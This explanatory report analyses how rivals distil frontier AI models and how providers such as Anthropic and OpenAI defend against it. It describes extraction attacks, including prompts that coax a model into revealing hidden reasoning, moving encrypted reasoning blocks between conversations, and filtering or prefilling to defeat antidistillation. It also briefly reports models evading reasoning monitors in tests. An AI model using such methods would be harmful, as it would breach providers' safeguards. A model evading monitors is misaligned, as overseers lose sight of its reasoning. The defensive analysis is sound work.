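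Training on more tokens doesn't necessarily make a better student. In *s1*, training on 59,000 examples worked hardly better than training on 1,000, and Lambert points out that adding a teacher's outputs to a company's own training data sometimes makes the student worse. The reported figures don't measure how much any competitor's model improved. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It says the student also gained dangerous biological and cyber abilities even though the exchanges contained little about those subjects, but it gives no scores for either claim.

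### How much rivals depend on distillation

Anthropic argues that the rapid progress of these Chinese companies depends "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models. Anthropic also supports export controls that limit China's access to advanced chips. If the companies caught up through distillation rather than their own innovation, those controls may be working better than they appear to. Anthropic adds that distillation on this scale also requires advanced chips, so restricting chips limits both distillation and the companies' own innovation.

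The security agencies go further and call distillation the "core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. They infer this from the campaigns' scale and sophistication, but scale shows only that the companies think distillation is worthwhile. Alibaba might have conducted 151 million exchanges because it couldn't have built a good model otherwise, or because distillation saved it a few months.

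In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, Wildeford and Bearman accept that Chinese companies have strong training capabilities of their own and make genuine advances, but argue that distillation makes this progress look more independent than it is. They compare this impression to the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American policymakers wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles. They also worry that the gains compound, because a company with better coding models can do AI research faster.

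Wildeford and Bearman concede that the amount of ability transferred is "unclear and disputed". One commenter objected that this admission seemed inconsistent with the rest of the article, which describes a serious threat. Wildeford and Bearman answer that distillation costs so little, and carries so few penalties, that companies will do more of it even if the benefit is modest. That is a reasonable argument for penalties, but it doesn't show how much the companies have gained so far.

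Benchmark scores can't establish how much rivals gained from distillation either. SCSP charts the gap between the best American and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. The gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158, a gap of 5 points. Most of the narrowing therefore came before the campaigns that Anthropic has counted, and the gap grew in 2025, when the agencies say several Chinese companies were distilling American models. It had shrunk again by the summer of 2026, when the largest campaigns took place. SCSP says that the narrowing doesn't show what caused it and that Chinese engineering has made real gains.

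Lambert thinks distillation helps the Chinese companies but isn't crucial. His main reason is that in reinforcement learning, most of the computing power goes to generating the student's own attempts, which another model's text can't replace. He considers the companies very good at reinforcement learning, based on their published research.

He applied the same reasoning to Kimi K3, writing in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that distillation from closed American models contributed "at most to a relatively small degree". He credits Moonshot's work on data, algorithms, architecture, tools and training environments. According to research notes on Moonshot's technical report, also titled *Kimi K3*, Moonshot followed pretraining and supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning to train expert models for different domains and levels of effort. It then combined them into one model through on-policy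 distillation, with its own experts as the teachers.

A long training process could still have included traces from Claude in the supervised fine-tuning, which gives the later stages their starting point. Lambert also made his judgement in July, before Anthropic reported Moonshot's further 23 million exchanges, and he had no access to the training data. The resemblance between Kimi K3's answers and Claude's is suggestive but has other possible explanations.

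A teacher can also contribute to reinforcement learning by setting tasks and grading attempts, and a count of the traces a student copies would not include this help. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to develop training environments, and that Zhipu used it to write tasks, filter data and judge outputs. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek of using Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning. Lambert thought it extremely unlikely that DeepSeek had done this during a live training run, because it had spread its access so widely.

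Lambert's view supports Anthropic's claim that distillation weakens export controls, even if the finished models owe most of their ability to other work. He describes distillation as a shortcut to more computing power, and says that getting access to banned models is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips. He doesn't accept that distillation keeps a student model permanently behind its teacher. He recalls that Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, which he attributes largely to Anthropic distilling Opus into Sonnet.

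To directly measure how much a rival's model depends on text from American models, someone would have to train it twice, once with that text and once without. Only the rival could do this exactly. An American company could approximate it by taking two copies of an earlier open-weight model from Moonshot or Alibaba, fine-tuning one on as many exchanges with its own model as the rival collected, and giving both the same reinforcement learning.

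### Training on other people's text

Many people find the American companies' complaint hypocritical. The headline of Antipov (2026), *Копировать интернет можно, копировать OpenAI нельзя. Moonshot обвинили в массовой дистилляции*, begins, in translation, "You can copy the internet, but you can't copy OpenAI". A reader of Wildeford and Bearman's article compared the companies to robbers complaining of a robbery. The companies trained their models on enormous amounts of text by people who had never agreed to it, so they seem poorly placed to object when someone trains on their models' output.

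Anthropic doesn't address this directly in its two accounts, but its definition of "illicit" distillation implies a reply. The company accepts distillation as a training method and objects to covert extraction through false identities, stolen payment cards and stolen credentials. SCSP likewise considers authorisation the key distinction. The point about fraud is a good one, since people can read public web pages without committing fraud. Authorisation is a weaker basis for the distinction, because many writers didn't authorise the use of their work to train Claude and GPT either.

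The objection does count against calling distillation theft of intellectual property, as Helberg did. The experts Shen quotes say a model's output isn't copyrighted. Wildeford and Bearman, who favour sanctions, admit that treating the extracted abilities as a trade secret would be a "novel interpretation" of the law. Breaking a provider's terms of service is a lesser charge. Lambert notes that these terms have long banned using outputs to build competing models, but that providers took no action against smaller developers who did so.

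Hypocrisy has no bearing on whether the campaigns took place or whether the resulting models are dangerous, but it is more relevant to what the companies are owed. A reader of Lambert's article adds that knowledge flows both ways, since Chinese developers publish their methods and release their models openly, so American companies are free to learn from them.

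## How providers withhold reasoning and screen requests

Many requests in these campaigns were meant to make a model reveal its hidden reasoning, and the senders spread them over thousands of accounts. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI described new defences against both tactics. These defences restrict who can read the teacher's reasoning, in what form, and how often someone can try to extract it, but they don't change the reasoning itself.

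### Showing a summary

Showing every customer summaries instead of reasoning traces works even against a distiller the provider hasn't noticed, and it removes much of the training value. In OpenAI's experiment, a student model trained on full traces scored 36.0% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known software flaws, compared with 26.2% for one trained on summaries, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report.

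A competitor can still train on the summaries or use them for trace inversion. Vaguer summaries would make both harder, but would be less useful to customers who want to follow the model's work. Recent Claude models include the summary only when the customer requests it, but a distiller can request it too.

### Training the model not to repeat its reasoning

Summarising a model's reasoning doesn't protect it if the model will write out the full trace in its reply. OpenAI trains its models to recognise and refuse requests for hidden reasoning, using past successful attacks as examples. The training also aims to keep the models willing to explain their answers in the ordinary way.

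Requests meant to distill a model's reasoning are hard to tell apart from ordinary ones. In February, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. A tutor preparing a lesson might ask for the same thing. The reply needn't match the hidden trace to be useful for training, since Yu and colleagues' student models improved when they trained on explanations that teacher models wrote on request. Training a model to refuse can therefore protect the trace, but not the knowledge in a good explanation. It may also fail on kinds of requests that the training examples didn't cover.

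### Why customers hold the encrypted reasoning

Providers could avoid some of these problems by never sending the trace to customers, even in encrypted form. They send it because a model keeps nothing between requests. Suppose an agent fixing a bug reasons about the cause, then has the customer's software run a test. When the result comes back, the provider runs the network again on the whole conversation. Without its earlier reasoning, the model would have to work out again what the test was for.

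The customer's software therefore stores the encrypted reasoning and returns it with the next request. According to AWS's *Thinking encryption*, returning it is strictly necessary only when Claude uses tools while reasoning. The provider also uses the encrypted block to verify that Claude wrote the reasoning, so a customer can't pass off invented reasoning as Claude's.

The provider could instead keep the trace on its own servers and continue from there, leaving the customer no encrypted block to move or alter. Privacy would be a bigger problem than space, since a trace of 30,000 tokens takes up roughly 100 kilobytes. Some customers have agreements that forbid storage, and Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking* says the company doesn't keep these customers' data after returning the response. Reasoning can also contain secrets, such as the passwords that Panfilov and colleagues recovered,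 so a central store of traces would attract thieves.

Providers now offer both encrypted reasoning and stored conversations. OpenAI returns encrypted reasoning when it doesn't store the conversation. Anthropic's *Make long-running agents faster with message threads* (2026) introduces a service in which the customer sends the conversation once and then sends only new content, so Anthropic has to keep the rest. Anthropic advertises the service for its speed, not its security. Storage wouldn't end extraction, because the model would still read its stored reasoning and someone could try to make it repeat the text.

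### Tying reasoning to its conversation, model and account

Encryption stops a customer from reading the block, but the provider's model has to read it. The operators of the campaign that OpenAI reported in September exploited this by moving encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and getting a model to write it out in readable form.

Both companies now check where returned reasoning came from. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that each block is tied to a particular model and to everything that came before the block (the developer's standing instructions, the list of tools and every earlier message). One way to check this is to compute a short fingerprint of the earlier text, seal it inside the encrypted block, and compute it again when the block returns. If someone has changed even one word, the two fingerprints differ.

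The check also catches harmless edits. Suppose an agent reads a 3,000-line log file in its second step and finds the one line it needs. To save tokens, the developer's software later replaces the file with the note "log checked". All the reasoning after the second step then fails the check, because the text it originally followed has changed.

Anthropic's service then returns an error, unless the developer has set it to drop the affected reasoning and continue. OpenAI's service drops the reasoning automatically. 许's Chinese report on Anthropic's announcement, *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, says Anthropic's rule covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 and applies to accounts created after August 31, 2026. This gives customers with older accounts more time to change their software, but it may also make those accounts more valuable to distillers.

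Both companies also stop older models from reading newer models' reasoning. Otherwise an attacker could take reasoning from a well-defended model and give it to an older one that is easier to manipulate. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic lets only the organisation that made the original request use the reasoning, so someone who collected encrypted blocks from public files, as Panfilov and colleagues did, could no longer have them decoded through another account.

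None of these checks stops a customer from adding a message to its own unaltered conversation that asks for the earlier reasoning. The reasoning block passes because it is in the right place, with the right model and account. The provider then has to rely on the model's refusal or on screening.

### Screening requests and replies

A classifier here is a model that estimates whether a text belongs to a certain category. OpenAI runs one classifier on incoming requests to find extraction attempts and another on the model's output to find leaked reasoning. The second checks both the reply and the values the model passes to outside tools, because a model could put its reasoning into a tool request and leave it out of the reply.

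Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier. In such designs, a model that needs little compute usually checks every request, and one that needs more rechecks whatever the first flags. 许 reports that Anthropic's classifier has blocked several new kinds of attack, including requests for earlier reasoning in a disguised form.

Anthropic gives the classifier's false-positive rate, the share of legitimate requests that it blocks by mistake, as below 0.1%. Suppose a provider receives 100 million legitimate requests a day. A rate of 0.1% would mean 100,000 wrongly blocked requests every day. Suppose also that the classifier catches 95% of real attempts. The share of blocked requests that are real attempts then depends on how many attempts there are:

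| Extraction attempts that day | Attempts caught | Legitimate requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 2.85 million | 100,000 | 97% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 100,000 | 9% |

The first row is close to the daily number of exchanges at the peak of Alibaba's campaign. On a day with few extraction attempts, most blocks would hit innocent customers, even though the classifier is just as accurate. Repeated blocks are therefore much better grounds for closing an account than a single block. An ordinary account that sends 800 requests a day would have fewer than one blocked by mistake on average, compared with about 760 if all 800 were extraction attempts. Anthropic accordingly sets tighter usage limits for accounts that keep attempting extraction.

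The average can also understate the problem for some users. If mistakes were independent, an agent that makes 200 requests to finish a task would have an 18% chance of at least one wrongful block. Real mistakes probably cluster, so most developers would never see one, while a few, such as those building tutoring software that asks for detailed explanations, would see many. 日本時事新聞 notes that OpenAI's account of its defences doesn't include a false-positive rate, so the companies can't be compared on this point.

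Classifiers also have trouble with requests that look innocent one at a time. Anthropic gives an example prompt, modelled on ones it has seen, that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with "complete and transparent reasoning". Many companies might send a prompt like that, but it becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts.

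### Finding groups of accounts

Providers compare accounts as well as messages to find such patterns. In DeepSeek's earlier campaign, Anthropic found identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It has built tools that look for these signs across large numbers of accounts, and shares technical indicators with other laboratories and cloud companies. It has also tightened identity checks for students, security researchers and start-ups, because distillers often set up fraudulent accounts through programmes for these groups.

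When OpenAI finds a network of accounts, it closes them together. It closes between several thousand and tens of thousands of accounts a week, and the number rose sharply over the summer of 2026. From November 20, anyone needs OpenAI's approval before running a service that connects third parties directly to its models, unless they are only building the models into a feature of their own app. The rule targets the resellers that distillers have used to hide among ordinary customers.

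Anthropic has closed tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some of them less than two hours after an attack began. Even in two hours, Alibaba's campaign would have completed almost 250,000 exchanges at its rate of nearly 3 million a day. Distillers can also open new accounts to replace the closed ones, as the proxy networks that Anthropic described in February routinely did.

Providers have even more trouble detecting a competitor that forwards its own customers' requests, as Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek did. Those requests come from real people with ordinary problems, so their text does little to distinguish them from normal use, and the provider has to rely on payment details, timing and technical traces of the connection.

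### How much extraction has fallen

OpenAI tested its defences by having six AI models attack them. The models saw only what an outside customer would see and adapted their methods as they went. The table shows the average success rate.

| Reasoning that the attacker tried to extract | GPT-6 Astra, with the defences it had at launch | GPT-6.2 Astra, with updated defences |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier question | 54.0% | 0.2% |
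| From the current question | 22.9% | 0.9% |

If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker trying to extract the reasoning from an earlier question would have needed about two attempts per trace on GPT-6 Astra and 500 on GPT-6.2 Astra. For the current question, the attacker would have needed about 4 and 111. The extra attempts would make extraction much more expensive and give OpenAI many more chances to notice the account.

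Real attempts aren't independent, however. An average of 0.2% could mean that every method almost always fails, or that one rare method works nearly every time. In the second case, an attacker who found the method could use it on thousands of questions until OpenAI noticed. The model and its defences also changed together, so the fall doesn't measure the effect of the defences alone. OpenAI has begun to apply some of the improvements to GPT-6 Astra, and a new test on that model would separate the effect of the defences from that of the change in model. The high starting figure is believable because Luo and colleagues had also elicited reasoning text from GPT-6 Astra.

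Anthropic says "early evidence" from live traffic suggests that distillers now harvest 90 to 99% less data. This estimate is based on the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extract, which Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes as 10 to 100 times lower than before. Anthropic can only count the tokens taken by distillers it recognises, so Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Says New Claude Defenses Cut AI Reasoning Extraction*, describes a fall in "suspected" extraction. If some distillers have switched to methods Anthropic can't detect, the true reduction is smaller.

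Anthropic also says it hasn't yet met a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt. Its figure therefore measures how well the defences worked against the attackers seen so far, most of whom had built their methods for the old system and have had little time to adapt to the new one.

Even a large reduction may leave a useful number of traces. A competitor that had been collecting a million would still get 10,000 to 100,000 after a cut of 90 to 99%, and Li, Cao and colleagues greatly improved a student model with 17,000. The cut could still hurt a company that already has a good reasoning model and needs traces on harder problems.

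Neither company has measured whether its defences slow rivals. A rival that loses access to Claude's traces can use summaries, invent traces from the answers, train on traces it collected earlier or go to another provider. Anthropic says distillers will move to models with weaker protection unless other developers, platforms and companies that run models for customers build defences too, and that it published its methods partly to persuade them to do so. OpenAI advises other developers to check tool requests as well as replies for leaks, and to record successful attacks so that they can repeat them after every update.

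### Costs to legitimate users

On September 24, 2026, Anthropic resumed charging for blocked requests to make repeated attempts expensive, but only when the safeguard responsible has a false-positive rate below 0.1%. Honest customers will occasionally pay for a request that produced nothing, though the direct cost should be small for most of them. A developer who spends $10,000 a month on requests of similar size would lose less than $10 a month on average. If a block stops an agent halfway through a long task, it could cost the developer much more.

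Binding reasoning to its conversation affects more people. Developers of long-running agents often shorten old messages, trim tool results or change settings partway through. With OpenAI's new models, the service discards the reasoning that follows any of these edits. The model then has to redo the reasoning, which takes more time and tokens and can make its answers worse. OpenAI advises developers to add to a conversation without rewriting it, and offers a tool that shortens conversations while preserving the later reasoning. Anthropic gives similar advice, and warns that the model loses access to any affected reasoning blocks a developer chooses to drop.

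These are mostly one-off problems for anyone who can update their software, although OpenAI's answer makes developers more dependent on its own tools. Anthropic lists the changed integrations, the mistaken blocks and the charges as drawbacks. It says it has also lost "meaningful revenue" by refusing trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. It argues that the industry's incentives favour doing nothing, because defences are expensive and distillers are paying customers. But a provider also has a commercial reason to refuse distillers, since a rival's cheaper copy could cost it more in the long run than it earns from them.

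### Less reasoning to inspect

Hiding the trace has a drawback that better engineering can't remove. O'Shei argues that users pay for the reasoning tokens and need to read them when an agent works on its own. Reasoning often shows the first sign that an agent has stopped following its instructions. If nobody outside the provider can see it, the agent may run longer and perhaps delete something before anyone notices.

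In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, the blogger patrick (2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves a log of each session on the user's computer, but the log contained a 600-character encrypted signature in place of readable reasoning. The reasoning that the program displays on request is a summary. A company that has promised its clients a record of why its agent acted can therefore log the instructions, actions and results, but not the reasoning. According to the post, full reasoning is available only under an enterprise agreement.

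The actions are the most important part of such a record because they show what the agent did, regardless of its stated reasoning. Summaries partly make up for the hidden reasoning, and even a full trace may omit part of what led to an answer. But a summariser that must be brief could drop the only sentence in which the agent considered ignoring an instruction, and the user would have no way to know.

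OpenAI's reply is, in effect, that it monitors the reasoning on everyone's behalf. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it has worked to preserve monitoring of its models' reasoning, which it calls a core research goal. It also reports that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, mainly when the test instructed them to, and that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Internal monitoring may catch serious misbehaviour that a customer would miss, since the provider sees far more traffic. But it doesn't help a customer who wants to know why an agent changed the wrong file, and it requires outsiders to trust the company's account of its own models.

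OpenAI's new usage policies make independent checks even harder because they explicitly forbid attempts to extract protected reasoning. According to 日本時事新聞, the policies apply even to people who don't train a model themselves. If so, a researcher who recovers a trace to check whether a model considered cheating breaks the same rule as a competitor who collects a million traces. Panfilov and colleagues found the weakness in encrypted reasoning through this kind of research. An exemption for approved researchers would let it continue without giving competitors the traces.

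## Changing the traces so that they teach less

Hiding a model's reasoning keeps it from honest customers as well as distillers. With antidistillation, the provider shows the reasoning but changes it so that a student model learns less from it. If this worked well enough, providers wouldn't need to hide traces. Other changes to the text are meant only to help the provider recognise a student later, without harming it. So far, researchers have tested antidistillation mainly with small open-weight models on mathematics problems.

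### Antidistillation sampling

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, proposed interfering with the teacher's choice of each token. A teacher often has several acceptable ways to continue, and their method tilts the choice towards the ones that would harm a student trained on them. The provider doesn't know which student a competitor will use, so it estimates the harm on a small model of its own, the proxy student. The teacher then picks token $v$ with probability

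$$p(v) \propto \exp\left(\frac{\log p_T(v)}{\tau} + \lambda\, \hat\Delta(v)\right),$$

where $p_T(v)$ is the teacher's usual probability for the token, $\tau$ is the temperature, $\hat\Delta(v)$ is the estimated harm and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. With $\lambda = 0$, this is ordinary sampling.

The obvious way to estimate the harm would be to train the proxy on each candidate token and measure how much worse it became at some task, but doing that for a whole vocabulary at every step would take far too long. Savani and colleagues found a shortcut. If $\ell$ is the proxy's loss on the task and $p_P$ its probability for a token, a very small training step on $v$ changes the loss in proportion to

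$$\nabla \ell \cdot \nabla \log p_P(v).$$

This product is the rate at which training on $v$ makes the proxy worse. It is also the rate at which $v$ becomes more likely as the proxy gets worse, and that is much easier to compute. The provider calculates $g = \nabla \ell$ once and makes two copies of the proxy, one with its weights $\theta_P$ moved slightly along $g$, which makes it worse at the task, and one with them moved the other way. At each position, it compares the two:

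$$\hat\Delta(v) = \frac{\log p(v; \theta_P + \epsilon g) - \log p(v; \theta_P - \epsilon g)}{2\epsilon}$$

Suppose the teacher is choosing between "So" and "Perhaps", with $\tau = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$. The numbers are invented.

| Token | Teacher | Worse copy | Better copy | Estimated harm | New probability, $\lambda = 0.5$ | New probability, $\lambda = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "So" | 0.80 | 0.495 | 0.505 | −1 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
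| "Perhaps" | 0.20 | 0.505 | 0.495 | +1 | 0.40 | 0.93 |

At the lower strength, the teacher writes "Perhaps" twice as often as before. At the higher strength, it almost always writes "Perhaps", even if "So" was right. If the teacher had started out 99% sure of "So", the lower strength would have left it 97% sure, so the method mostly changes tokens the teacher is undecided about.

In the main experiment, the teacher was a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled into Qwen, the proxy was a smaller Qwen model and the student was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, the teacher scored 72% and its student up to 52%. When the defence lowered the teacher's accuracy by about 4%, the student's score fell to as low as 40%. When a higher temperature lowered the teacher's accuracy by the same amount, the student still scored 52%.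 On GSM8K, the school word problems, lowering the teacher's score from 90% to 89% lowered the student's from 65% to 56%. Random changes of the same size harmed the student less, so the estimate of harm contains useful information.

These results made antidistillation look promising in 2025, but the student was trained on the teacher's output with no attempt to clean it up first.

### Changes that are harder to notice

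Antidistillation sampling can damage a trace so visibly that anyone collecting traces would notice. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) includes a trace answering a question about how long a man spends with his dog each day. The teacher correctly works out 72 minutes, then writes "Palest", repeats the answer and fills line after line with "xD".

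*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues, 2026) argues that a provider should change only a few well-chosen places in a trace. Under simplified assumptions, it shows that the upper limit on how far the altered text departs from the teacher's normal output grows in proportion to the number of tokens changed. Its method, TraceGuard, deletes sentences that begin with words such as "Wait", "Hmm" or "Alright". Earlier research had found that sentences in which a model plans or doubts have an unusually large influence on the rest of its reasoning. TraceGuard makes the deletions after the teacher has given its answer, so the teacher's accuracy doesn't change.

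The table shows students' accuracy in per cent, again with DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the teacher. MATH is a set of competition problems.

| Most sentences deleted per trace | Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | Gemma-3-1B, MATH | Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9 | 20.1 | 49.2 | 37.0 |
| 10 | 18.2 | 18.2 | 49.1 | 36.2 |
| 20 | 16.9 | 16.6 | 45.3 | 33.2 |
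| 50 | 15.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 | 31.7 |

Deleting random sentences did much less harm. This fits a result from Li, Cao and colleagues, whose larger student scored 3.3 points lower when they removed sentences containing words such as "wait". TraceGuard also leaves the teacher's accuracy unchanged, whereas antidistillation sampling had to lower the teacher's MATH score from 66.9% to 53.7% to bring the larger Llama student down to 15.5%.

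The evidence that TraceGuard is hard to notice is weaker. A judge model gave 32 traces coherence scores out of 10. Unaltered traces averaged 9.6, TraceGuard's 7.3, and those from antidistillation sampling 3.1. But the test used TraceGuard's mildest setting, which had lowered the student's score by 2.7 points, while antidistillation sampling at the tested strength had lowered it by 4.7. Deleting more sentences also made the text steadily less predictable to another language model, and a distiller could measure that change. TraceGuard has little to delete if the teacher rarely writes "wait", which may be true of models whose reasoning is highly compressed.

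### A student that chooses its examples

Even a distiller who can't tell how a provider changed the traces can find out which ones help. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, treat antidistillation as a contest. The provider may change the teacher's output only so far before customers suffer, and the student may give some of the resulting traces more weight than others. If trace $i$ has value $v_i$ to the student, the student's best response is to give it the weight

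$$w_i = \frac{e^{\eta v_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta v_j}},$$

where $\eta$ sets how selective it is. The value is essentially the estimate from antidistillation sampling with its sign reversed: how much training on the trace would help with the task. The competitor has the advantage here, because it can measure this on its actual student, while the provider has to guess with a proxy.

Allouah and colleagues also derived a simpler defence, called product of experts, which combines the probabilities of the teacher and the proxy $P$:

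$$p(v) \propto p_T(v)^{1-\gamma}\, p_P(v)^{\gamma}$$

The defence suppresses tokens that the teacher considers much more likely than the proxy does, on the theory that these tokens carry what the student has not learned yet. In the example above, if the proxy gave both tokens a probability of 0.5 and $\gamma$ were 0.65, the teacher's probability for "So" would fall from 0.80 to 0.62. The defence needs no gradients and runs the proxy only once per token.

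They tested both defences with the same kinds of teacher, proxy and student that Savani and colleagues used. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the last column shows how long the teacher took to write its traces compared with normal.

| Test | Defence | Teacher | Ordinary student | Selective student | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87 | 57 | 57 | 1.0 |
| GSM8K | Antidistillation sampling | 82 | 34 | 52 | 2.9 |
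| GSM8K | Product of experts | 82 | 39 | 49 | 1.6 |
| MATH | None | 62 | 15 | 15 | 1.0 |
| MATH | Antidistillation sampling | 61 | 9 | 13 | 3.9 |
| MATH | Product of experts | 60 | 9 | 13 | 2.3 |

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling seemed to lower the student's accuracy by 23 points and the teacher's by 5. The selective student lost only 5 points, while the teacher still lost 5 and the provider's computing time nearly tripled. Real competitors would probably lose even less, since this student only reweighted traces it already had and never cleaned one up or sampled a second answer to a question.

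### How much the competitor is allowed to do

Libon and colleagues tried those two things on antidistillation sampling. They argue that no one can judge whether a defence works without specifying what the competitor can do, and they propose stating how many requests it can send, how many different questions it has, and what the service lets it control and see. In earlier tests, researchers had assumed, mostly without saying so, that the competitor asks each question once and trains on the unaltered reply.

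They kept to settings in which the teacher still scored at least 70% on GSM8K. In the original test, training on traces from the stronger of these settings made the student perform worse than not training on them at all. Deleting repeated characters, lines and phrases made the traces useful again at every setting. Allouah and colleagues had gained much less from filtering, perhaps because they discarded every trace that contained long repetitions. Their filter would also have removed the trace about the dog, although its reasoning is sound until the nonsense begins.

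Repeating the questions the teacher had got wrong also helped. With twice as many requests as questions, the student recovered almost completely at the three mildest settings. Libon and colleagues suggest that such tests should allow the competitor as many attempts per question as an ordinary customer would need. If the defence makes the teacher so unreliable that a customer needs 1.5 attempts on average to get a correct answer, the competitor should have 1.5 too. At the stronger settings, this allowance was enough for a nearly complete recovery.

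Fixing the first word of the reply added about 5 points more. A single ordinary word there made the teacher's predictions of the following words more certain, and the defence has little effect when those predictions are certain. Some services allow this kind of prefilling, but Anthropic removed it with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. How well the defence works can therefore depend greatly on whether the service allows prefilling.

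Libon and colleagues worry that companies and governments will rely on protection that works only against careless opponents. At least one related measure has already reached customers. According to their paper, leaked source code for Claude Code showed that Anthropic's service silently added made-up tool definitions to some sessions, which would contaminate the data of anyone recording those sessions.

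### What readers lose

The defences that change the teacher's choice of tokens also make its answers less accurate. A fall from 87% to 82% on GSM8K means about 40% more wrong answers. Customers who pay for a frontier model because it is slightly better than its rivals are unlikely to accept that.

Altered reasoning is also harder to check. Allouah and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate traces by whether a reader could identify and verify each step. Product of experts got ratings much closer to the unaltered teacher's than antidistillation sampling did, and a person who rated 30 of the traces without knowing their source largely agreed with Claude. The better ratings make sense because a small proxy rarely assigns a high probability to nonsense. But the text the reader gets is then partly determined by a weaker model.

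Readers are less likely to notice what TraceGuard removes. It deletes sentences such as "Wait, I made a mistake", which makes the model's reasoning look smoother and more confident than it was. Someone supervising an agent would particularly want to see those sentences.

An extreme case is a method by Ma and colleagues that rewrites finished traces. It lowered a student's GSM8K score from 57.7% to 8.6% while the teacher's rose slightly, but it left the student almost no reasoning to learn from. Allouah and colleagues examined the published training data and found that the rewriting had cut the median trace from 240 words to 2. A customer given such traces would also get almost no reasoning.

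None of these experiments involved code. A stray word is a nuisance in a mathematics solution, but it can stop a program from running.

### What survives reinforcement learning

All of these tests stopped after fine-tuning, but a real competitor would probably go on to reinforcement learning. To find out whether the damage lasts through that stage, Javaheri and colleagues tried antidistillation sampling at different strengths on two students. Each cell in the table gives a student's average accuracy on three mathematics tests before and after reinforcement learning.

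| Traces used for fine-tuning | Loss in teacher's accuracy | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.3 → 40.3 | 12.1 → 24.3 |
| Unaltered | None | 38.0 → 40.6 | 18.5 → 27.9 |
| Mildly altered | 10% | 34.9 → 40.8 | 17.1 → 22.3 |
| More strongly altered | 30% | 30.7 → 41.3 | 14.0 → 21.4 |
| Very strongly altered | 86% | 13.1 → 34.3 | Not tested |

For the Qwen student, the defence failed at every strength a provider might consider. A 7-point gap after fine-tuning had disappeared by the end of reinforcement learning, and the only traces that did lasting harm came from a teacher whose own performance had been ruined. But this student had little to gain from distillation, since unaltered traces left it only 0.3 points ahead of a copy trained with reinforcement learning alone. Its score on Minerva Math, one of the two harder tests, is better evidence. Unaltered traces raised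 that score by 2.5 points, and the two milder settings of the defence removed almost none of the gain.

The Llama student benefited more from distillation, and the defence worked on it. Students trained on altered traces scored 2 to 3 points below the one that had never seen a trace. Javaheri and colleagues accept that the method may sometimes work, but suspect that these students did worse because their teacher was worse. The competitor ends up with a worse student either way, but the cause matters to the provider, because the defence had no noticeable effect until the teacher had lost about a tenth of its accuracy.

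Their case against summaries is stronger. It rests on Llama-3.2-3B students trained either on an open-weight teacher's real traces or on solutions that a weak model had expanded from summaries. Each cell again shows accuracy before and after reinforcement learning.

| Text used for fine-tuning | GSM8K | Minerva Math | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 → 40.7 | 3.1 → 17.3 | 2.6 → 14.8 |
| Real traces | 33.4 → 48.7 | 13.7 → 23.6 | 12.4 → 19.4 |
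| Expanded summaries | 24.0 → 36.7 | 10.3 → 22.5 | 10.4 → 21.0 |

The student trained on expanded summaries caught up on the two harder tests but stayed 12 points behind on GSM8K, where it did worse than with no distillation. Javaheri and colleagues give more weight to the harder tests because competitors would mostly want help with difficult problems. A second round of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning closed the gap on GSM8K but put the student about 2 points behind on the harder tests, so real traces may keep a small advantage.

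The improvement didn't come from the weak model. Solutions it wrote without seeing the summaries gave the student no lasting benefit, and the unexpanded summaries didn't either.

The researchers then tested the approach on closed models, using the summaries and answers that any customer receives. For comparison, they recovered the full hidden traces of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. After reinforcement learning, students trained on the hidden traces averaged about 20% on the two harder tests, compared with 16% for a student that had only reinforcement learning. Students trained on expanded summaries did about as well as those trained on the hidden traces. The approach also worked with Gemini 3.6 Flash, but the researchers had no hidden traces from that model for comparison.

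### Why a poor imitation can be enough

Reinforcement learning needs only an occasional correct solution, and damaged traces may be enough to supply it. Suppose good traces raise a student's success rate on a hard problem from almost nothing to 5%, and damaged traces raise it to only 1%. Right after fine-tuning, the student trained on damaged traces is a fifth as accurate, which looks like a success for the provider. But in a group of sixteen attempts, the student trained on good traces has a 56% chance of finding at least one correct solution, and the student trained on damaged traces has a 15% chance. Both will soon have correct solutions to learn from, and each success makes the next more likely.

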